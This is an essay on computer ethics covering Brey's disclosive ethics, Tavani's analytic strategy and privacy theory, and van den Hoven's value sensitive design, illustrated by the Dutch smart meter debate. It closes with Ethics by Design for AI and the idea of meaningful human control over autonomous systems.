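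Introna had already made a related criticism in 2005. He thought that disclosive ethics should reveal the hidden politics and interests in a technology without deciding in advance which values should prevail. Brey regards this as a more descriptive version of the approach. He defends his own version by arguing that the values on the list are *public values*, which society widely accepts, so findings about them are more likely to lead to better policies and designs.

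That answers the charge that the values are merely Brey's, but not the worry about what a list leaves out. He reduces this problem by letting researchers add to the list, and he later suggested trust, community, human dignity and accountability. The stronger reply to the 2007 criticism is that mainstream computer ethicists also select their issues, by waiting for a public dispute, and this favours people who can start one. Brey's choice of values also doesn't determine what researchers will find. Whether a search engine favours large sites is a question of fact that someone who does not share his priorities can check.

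### Had Moor already said it?

Another objection is that Brey was repeating Moor, who had described "invisible programming values" fifteen years earlier. Brey summarises Moor's position with the sentence about policy vacuums in how people *use* computers, and says Moor did not sufficiently recognise the work of revealing what looks neutral. This is a little unfair, given Moor's SABRE example.

Still, Moor gave no procedure for finding other cases. Brey explains where to start, how much theory to use and whom to ask for help, and in 2009 he explained what it means for a value to be in a program. Moor mostly wanted new policies, but Brey points out that people can sometimes solve a moral problem by redesigning or removing the technology. Brey later pursued this option under the name Ethics by Design.

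### Tavani's steps

Tavani and Richard Spinello reprinted "Disclosive Computer Ethics" in their anthology *Readings in CyberEthics* (2004), beside papers by Moor and Johnson. Tavani also used Brey's approach in his textbook, *Ethics and Technology*, which reached a fifth edition. He calls the subject "cyberethics", because "computer ethics" might suggest that the field concerns only stand-alone machines or only computing professionals.

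The first chapter ends with what Tavani calls a comprehensive strategy. McKinlay (2017), in *Introduction to Cyberethics*, a lecturer's notes on the chapter, explains how Tavani arrives at it. He begins with the three stages of ordinary applied ethics, which are to identify a problem, analyse it and apply moral theory. He then adds Moor's vacuums and muddles, and finally Brey's disclosure. In outline, the strategy is as follows:

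1. Identify a practice, or a feature of a technology, that is morally controversial. Disclose any hidden features with moral implications. If the question turns out to be purely descriptive, assess the social effects and stop. If it concerns professional conduct, consult the relevant codes. Go on if a moral issue remains.
2. Analyse the issue by clarifying the concepts and putting it in context. If there is a policy vacuum, clear up any conceptual muddles behind it.
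3. Deliberate. Apply one or more ethical theories, then check the resulting argument by the ordinary standards of logic.

The later chapters provide tools for ethical analysis. Chapter 2 covers ethical theories, including Moor's "just consequentialism", which rules out unjust policies and then compares the consequences of the rest. Chapter 3 shows students how to test arguments, and chapter 4 covers professional codes.

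Tavani's order makes sense, because people can't notice that a practice lacks a rule until they have seen the practice. But his first step fits Brey's approach awkwardly. A morally opaque practice is by definition not controversial, so a student who looks only for controversies will never reach the instruction to disclose. The strategy works best if "controversial" means "would be controversial if people knew about it". The strategy also leaves out Brey's theoretical level, since students apply theories and do not develop them, and a student working alone has to do the work of Brey's team of specialists. These simplifications are reasonable in an undergraduate textbook.

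### Data mining, step by step

Data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of records, is a good test of the method. Brey had cited Tavani's 1999 article on it as an example of disclosive work before Tavani adopted the label. In the textbook's version, a junior executive called Lee applies to a credit union for a loan to buy an expensive car. The credit union's software has found that executives with similar incomes and spending habits often leave their jobs to start businesses, most of which fail. It therefore places Lee in a high-risk group, although Lee has no plans to start a business and doesn't know the group exists.

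The credit union is judging a lending risk, but disclosure shows that it has also used information for a purpose Lee never had in mind and produced a new statement about Lee that appears nowhere in the original records. Privacy and fairness are both at stake, and no professional code settles the matter, so the analysis continues.

The second step reveals a policy vacuum, or at least it did when Tavani first wrote about the subject. Traditional privacy rules protected confidential records and their transfer between organisations, but here the information comes from patterns in the lender's own files. The vacuum stems from a muddle about whether a statistic about a group counts as personal information about Lee. If it does, Lee may have a claim to see and correct it; otherwise, existing protections may never apply.

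The theories then support different conclusions. A utilitarian might accept the practice if better predictions made loans cheaper for most people. Someone who thinks people must not be treated merely as means would object that Lee never agreed to it. One defensible policy is to let lenders mine their records only if they tell applicants beforehand and let them challenge the result. The method does not prove that this policy is right, but a student who had skipped the disclosure step would probably have discussed only whether Lee could afford the car.

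### Unique machines and ordinary morals

Tavani's 2002 article on the uniqueness debate examines an inference that many participants had made without noticing. Maner wrote in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* that some moral issues are unique because they "inherit the unique properties of the technology". Tavani considers this a fallacy. Computers may have unique features, and they certainly raise moral issues, but it does not follow that any of those issues is unique. In online bullying, for example, the technology may make the attack easy and anonymous, but tormenting someone is not a new kind of wrong.

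Johnson had said much the same about one of Maner's examples, but Tavani identified the general mistake. He noted that a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion, so unique moral issues may still exist, but those who believe in them need other evidence. In the same volume of the journal, Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, challenged the next step in the argument. They argued that even a unique topic would not make the discipline that studies it unique. They pointed to environmental ethics, which is a distinct field although it shares concerns such as the value of life with other fields.

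Tavani returns to Moor to argue that policy vacuums need attention whether or not the issues behind them are new in kind, so justifying the field does not require showing that its issues are unique. His own view is nearer to Johnson's than to Maner's. In the preface to the fifth edition, he describes most new issues as variations on existing ones, though he grants that some technologies do not at first fit easily into conventional moral categories.

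### Having privacy and controlling information

Tavani's main work on moral theory concerns privacy, and he did much of it with Moor. In a 2001 article on privacy-enhancing technologies, they rejected the common view that privacy is simply control over information about oneself. Under their alternative, the *restricted access/limited control theory*, people have privacy in a situation when they are protected in it from intrusion, interference and access to their information by others. Control is not part of this definition, but it is one way to manage privacy and helps to justify it.

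Privacy is different from control over information. Someone who freely publishes every detail of her life controls that information but has little privacy left. A hospital patient cannot decide which nurse or clerk opens his file, but he still has privacy if strict rules keep everyone else out. People still need some control, which Tavani and Moor divide into *choice* about which situations to enter, *consent* to others' access, and the ability to see and *correct* what others hold.

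The theory also distinguishes a loss of privacy from a violation of it. A student working alone in a computer lab late at night has *natural* privacy, which she loses when the lab's coordinator walks in to lock up, though he has done nothing wrong. If he then followed her home and looked through her keyhole, he would violate her *normative* privacy, because laws and customs protect people in their homes.

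One objection is that "situation" is too vague for a theory to depend on, since it might mean a place, a relationship, an activity or a database. Moor replies that he left the term open on purpose, because nothing is private in itself. For example, American state universities often publish what they pay their professors, while many private colleges keep the same information confidential. This is a reason to use a broad term, but it does not show how to decide which situations deserve protection. Moor partly addresses this by requiring that the rules for private situations be clear and known to the people they affect. The credit union fails this test, since Lee does not know what it does with the records.

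The theory would also change the second stage of Brey's search engine study. Brey loosely defines privacy as control, so a search company might answer him by adding a page of privacy settings. Tavani and Moor would still ask what protects the users who never open that page and the people whose names strangers search for.

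## Van den Hoven on turning values into design requirements

Value sensitive design treats moral values as requirements from the start of a design. Batya Friedman and colleagues began it in human–computer interaction, and Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, dates their work from the 1980s. Van den Hoven gave a philosophical argument for the approach and brought it into European research policy as *responsible innovation*. He chaired an expert group on the subject for the European Commission. In his lecture slides, *Responsible Innovation*, he dates the group's work to 2011–2013 and estimates funding for such research at €500 million.

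### The design turn

Philosophers have long argued about a runaway trolley that will kill five people tied to a track unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one. Engineers tend to reply that this is a stupid piece of infrastructure. In *The use of normative theories in computer ethics*, van den Hoven admits that the reply breaks the rules of the thought experiment, but he thinks it is the right one for anybody who wants fewer deaths. Real dilemmas result from hundreds of earlier design decisions, and an ethicist who starts with the final choice is too late to influence those decisions.

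He calls this change of focus the "design turn" in applied ethics. By his account, moral philosophers in the early twentieth century mostly studied the meaning of words such as "good". In the 1960s they turned to practical problems such as war and abortion, and some now work on the institutions and technologies that produce such problems. Engineers have also moved closer to philosophers' concerns. Van den Hoven (2017) writes in *Ethics for the Digital Age* that the first computer builders thought mainly about the machine. Their successors in the 1970s and 1980s studied users and workplaces, often just to keep projects from failing. Later still, designers began to treat people's values as important in themselves.

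Van den Hoven adds a *design vacuum* to Moor's policy vacuum. In a design vacuum, people do not know which systems to build or which lines of code to write. The addition is useful because a legislature can put off making a rule, but a programmer has to write some code, which will settle the matter for users in the meantime.

### From a value to a specification

Engineers cannot build a general demand such as reliability directly, so they use *functional decomposition*, breaking the demand down until each part is specific enough to build. Van den Hoven wants them to do the same with moral values such as privacy, and to list the resulting requirements, which he calls "moral specs", in the specification beside storage capacity and speed.

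The usual tool is the *values hierarchy*, which his Delft colleague Ibo van de Poel proposed. Values are at the top. Below them are norms, which state what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and below those are design requirements. One of van den Hoven's slides starts with privacy, moves to concerns such as security and data quality, and ends with requirements such as pseudonymization (replacing names with codes) and coarse graining (recording less detail). A designer can also start at the bottom and ask what each requirement is for. This may reveal values that nobody had stated, much as Brey's disclosure does.

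But no one can deduce the lower levels from the upper ones. Van de Poel shows this with a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect very little data and delete it soon. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users choose who sees what, and a database to store their choices. If it means that information should stay in its proper context, the app needs rules that let data reach a doctor but not an employer. Van den Hoven makes the same point about online democracy. A government that understands democracy as direct voting will buy voting software, while one that understands it as citizens' power to contest decisions will give them documents and ways to protest. Someone has to choose between these conceptions before the engineers can start, so the conceptual muddles Moor described also arise in design.

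Designers should do all this early, but then they face the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology. Early on, they are free to change a design but know little about its effects, and by the time they know more, the design is hard to change.

Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and internet access, illustrates the difficulty. Google tested it in 2014 and stopped the project in 2015 after public resistance. Van den Hoven blames a failure to deal with moral considerations, and Google could certainly have predicted some of the objections. But people also felt that the glasses intruded on them even when the camera was not recording. Van de Poel cites this as an example of a technology changing what privacy required, and designers could hardly have learned it before anyone wore the glasses. He therefore recommends monitoring products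 in use and redesigning them if necessary, which is easier with an app than with a device already installed in millions of homes.

### The Dutch smart meter

Van den Hoven's main example is a device of that kind, a household electricity meter. The Dutch government wanted every household to have one that reported its electricity use, so that companies could predict and reduce peaks in demand. In van den Hoven's account, the meter could take a reading every 7 seconds, and the companies would store the readings for data mining. With some effort, they could tell which film a household had watched. Privacy groups called the meter a spying device, and the upper house of parliament rejected the plan on data protection grounds.

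Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, report that the bills provided for electricity readings only every quarter of an hour and gas readings every hour. A reading every 7 seconds makes about 12,300 a day, compared with 96 at quarter-hour intervals. Meters may have been capable of 7-second readings, but the bills before parliament did not provide for them.

This weakens the story about the film, because identifying a programme from a television's power use requires readings seconds or minutes apart. The privacy problem remains, though, because quarter-hourly readings show patterns of behaviour and perhaps what kinds of appliances people own. Even daily readings show when a house is empty, which would be useful to a burglar.

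The Dutch data protection authority objected to the plan in June 2008, but accepted that it complied with the data protection act after the minister amended it. The lower house passed the bills in July. The Dutch consumers' association was not satisfied and commissioned Cuijpers and Koops, two legal scholars at Tilburg, to test the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The article protects private life and the home, and allows a public authority to interfere only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the government had not shown that either the detailed readings or a compulsory meter was necessary.

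The debate of 7 April 2009 was partly about this distinction. In the official record, the Eerste Kamer's *Energie-efficiëntie* (2009), Senator Reuten says that the authority had tested the plan only against the data protection act, so the upper house should test it against Article 8 itself. The penalties alarmed senators most. Anyone who refused a meter would commit an economic offence and risk a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. The upper house cannot amend bills, so it withheld its consent until the minister promised changes.

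### What a privacy specification would have changed

The designers could have started from the norm that nobody outside a home should be able to work out what its residents are doing, and then asked what each purpose of the meter required.

| Purpose | What the amended bills provided | What would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Helping residents save energy | Daily readings to the supplier, and more detailed ones with consent | A display inside the home |
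| Billing | Daily readings to the supplier | One total per billing period |
| Managing the grid | Quarter-hourly readings from each home | A total for the neighbourhood |

*Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid* describes protocols that calculate the neighbourhood total without anyone seeing the individual readings. They use *homomorphic encryption*, which allows a computer to add up encrypted numbers and reveal only the sum.

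A simpler scheme illustrates the idea. Three homes use 300, 500 and 200 watt-hours in 15 minutes. Their meters jointly generate secret numbers that add up to zero, say 4,000, −7,000 and 3,000. Each meter adds its secret number to its reading, so the grid operator receives 4,300, −6,500 and 3,200. None of these shows what a home used, but they add up to the correct total of 1,000. A single meter can also use secret numbers that add up to zero over a billing period, so the supplier learns only how much to charge.

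The scheme has limits. A total that is too low may suggest that somebody in the street is stealing electricity, but it doesn't identify the thief. Encryption could not have removed the threat of prison either. Van den Hoven thinks the problems would probably not have arisen if engineers had taken privacy seriously from the start. This is plausible for the problems with the readings, but Cuijpers and Koops call the compulsory rollout the largest stumbling block, and legislators made that decision. Johnson's advice to look at the people and institutions around a device applies here too.

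In another Dutch case, the upper house rejected a national electronic patient record system over privacy and security concerns, after ten years of preparation and an estimated €300 million in spending.

### The law and the meters that followed

Parliament passed an amended law in February 2011. Households could refuse the meter, accept it but have the operator stop reading it, accept a standard set of readings, or agree to more. The standard set allowed a reading every two months, one for the annual bill, others when somebody moved house or changed supplier, and any needed for technical management. Quarter-hourly readings would have produced 35,040 a year. Parliament protected privacy mainly by limiting who could read the meter and when, which required no new cryptography. Hoepman doubted in *Opt-in, now that's clever!* that the law did enough and argued that meters should be read only if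 people opted in.

Cuijpers and Koops warned that the right to refuse a smart meter might not last, because European directives aimed to put one in 80 per cent of homes. That right has now partly gone, though officials give a different reason. The Energy Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires meters to measure separately the electricity a home takes and the electricity it feeds back. Netbeheer Nederland (2025), the grid operators' association, says that customers whose meters cannot do this will get new ones. According to the official gazette, Staatscourant (2025), all small connections must have a smart or digital meter.

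People can still refuse to have their meter read remotely. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van den Berg (JA21)* (2026), a minister answering questions in the lower house says that they may have the communication function switched off or choose a digital meter, and then send in the readings themselves. The law therefore requires them to measure their electricity but not to let the meter transmit the readings. A privacy specification might well have made the same distinction in 2008.

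Operators expect to install the current, fifth-generation meter until autumn 2027. For the next generation, they are buying the measuring module, communications hardware, software and encryption separately, and the minister says the module's Chinese and French makers will not be able to read the data. This protects households from outsiders, but the Dutch still rely largely on rules to protect individual readings from the operator. These include the list of approved purposes in Netbeheer Nederland's *Goedgekeurde use cases* (2025), one of which is locating power cuts.

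### Moral overload and the duty to innovate

In 2008 the government had reason to make the grid more efficient and to protect people's homes, but its plan did not allow it to do both. Van den Hoven and his co-authors call this *moral overload*, the condition of being bound by obligations or values that one cannot meet all at once. *What Do We Have to Lose?* cites Kuran's earlier use of the term for a slightly different condition, in which people lack the money or other resources to do what they think they should.

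Van den Hoven's response is a duty to innovate:

1. As the world is now, people cannot meet two or more of their obligations together.
2. This is a contingent fact, which could change.
3. By innovating now, they can bring about a world in which they can meet all of them later.
4. They therefore have an obligation now to innovate.

The idea behind this principle comes from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that people have a higher-order obligation to arrange things so that their obligations do not conflict. Van den Hoven used her idea in 2010 to argue for preventing dilemmas. The later principle also applies to people already in a dilemma.

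Contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic show how values might be turned into design requirements. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, argue that governments did not have to choose between health and privacy. Several countries abandoned apps that collected data centrally. In Europe more people took up apps that used Bluetooth signals between phones to warn users who had been near an infected person, without a central record of everyone's contacts. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven also warn against treating any app as a substitute for testing and manual contact tracing.

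However, the principle is in tension with van den Hoven's claim that the duty to innovate is an exception to the rule that "ought" implies "can", under which nobody has a duty to do the impossible. He considers it an exception because people may have to look for a solution without any guarantee of finding one. But the principle gives them a duty only if step 3 is true, meaning that they can bring the change about. The duty therefore never goes beyond their abilities and is not an exception.

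The best solution is probably to separate trying from succeeding. Engineers in 2008 could try to design a smart meter that protects privacy, whether or not they would succeed, so a duty to try respects the ordinary rule. Step 3 should then be that innovation *might* bring the change about. But some future invention might resolve almost any conflict, so people who already have too many obligations would acquire another for each conflict they face. The principle needs some threshold for how likely success must be and how much effort it is worth, and van den Hoven does not give one.

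Step 2 also excludes more than it may seem to. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* points out that engineering can help when values conflict only because of the limits of current technology. Encrypted totals can reconcile privacy with planning for peaks in demand, but to find out which household is stealing electricity, an operator has to learn something about that household. The principle also offers no guidance on what to do until the invention arrives. Van de Poel lists other options, such as setting a minimum that a design must meet for each value. The Dutch law of 2011 was closer to this than to an innovation.

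### Moralism, relativism and technical fixes

The charge of *moralism* is that engineers should not build moral values into products. Van den Hoven replies that no technology is neutral, so products will contain values even if engineers don't discuss them, and commercial pressure, habit or bad intentions will then determine which ones. Anyone who accepts Brey's account of embedded values should find this convincing.

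*Relativism* is harder to answer. People hold very different values, and van den Hoven himself mentions research suggesting that even Europeans do not share a stable set. He again replies that designers should state their values openly, see what results and adjust. This makes disagreement visible but does not settle it. Van de Poel adds that people can sometimes agree on a requirement for different reasons. For example, one person may want meter readings to stay in the house because she values privacy, while her neighbour wants the same because he is afraid of burglars.

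Others complain that such solutions are mere *technical fixes*, which make a moral problem go away without solving it. Van den Hoven takes no position on this, saying only that people ought to pursue innovation where it would let them meet both obligations. He can leave the question open because a household whose readings stay private is better off whatever the solution is called. The objection has more force when a fix addresses only the technical part of a problem. Encryption, for example, would have kept a meter's readings private, but people could still have gone to prison for refusing the meter.

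In *The moral psychology of value sensitive design*, Umbrello (2018) makes a separate criticism about where the values come from. He argues that the approach claims to rest on universal values but mostly relies on the moral intuitions of the people consulted. Psychologists have found that such intuitions are open to bias, and Umbrello thinks new and complicated technologies make this worse. He would keep the method but add simple aids to judgement. One, which he takes from another researcher, is to imagine the technology as a person. A smart meter would then be someone who stands in the hall and records the family's electricity use every fifteen minutes. This makes the intrusion easy to feel, but it replaces one intuition with another and may make the meter seem more sinister than it is.

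### Ethics by Design and AI

Brey took a different approach to setting requirements. He and Brandt Dainow developed *Ethics by Design* for artificial intelligence, which the European Commission published as guidance in 2021. They derive requirements for AI systems from six values (human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability), then assign tasks to the stages of development, from setting objectives through collecting data to testing. For fairness, for example, developers should look for bias in the data when they collect it and in the system's results when they test it.

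In Friedman's approach, designers find out what matters to the people a system will affect, whereas in Brey's they are given the values at the outset. A software team can adopt Brey's version more easily because it fits the way they already work and doesn't require a philosophical inquiry first. But the old worry about what his list leaves out applies here too.

Van den Hoven's recent work gives some support to that worry. Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven, in *Ethics of AI*, a chapter in a handbook that Delft Design for Values (2025) announced, accept lists of values as a good starting point but find that they often fall short because so much depends on context. Detecting fraud raises different problems from processing language, and new values may emerge in each. The major moral theories lack the detail to fill this gap. The chapter recommends combining design for values with "mid-level"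 theories that are specific enough to guide a design, such as John Rawls's theory of justice or an account of what makes influence manipulative.

Machine learning also makes it harder to keep a value in a system. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, point out that people may not understand how such a system learns certain things, and they call for a modified version of value sensitive design. A meter that stores only two-monthly totals will continue to do so, but a system that keeps learning after release may drift from its specification, so its developers have to keep checking it.

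In 2018, van den Hoven and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a specification for the value of *meaningful human control* over autonomous systems. They set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. A person who merely presses a button to approve each decision may therefore not have control, while a well-designed system might remain under control without anyone watching every step.
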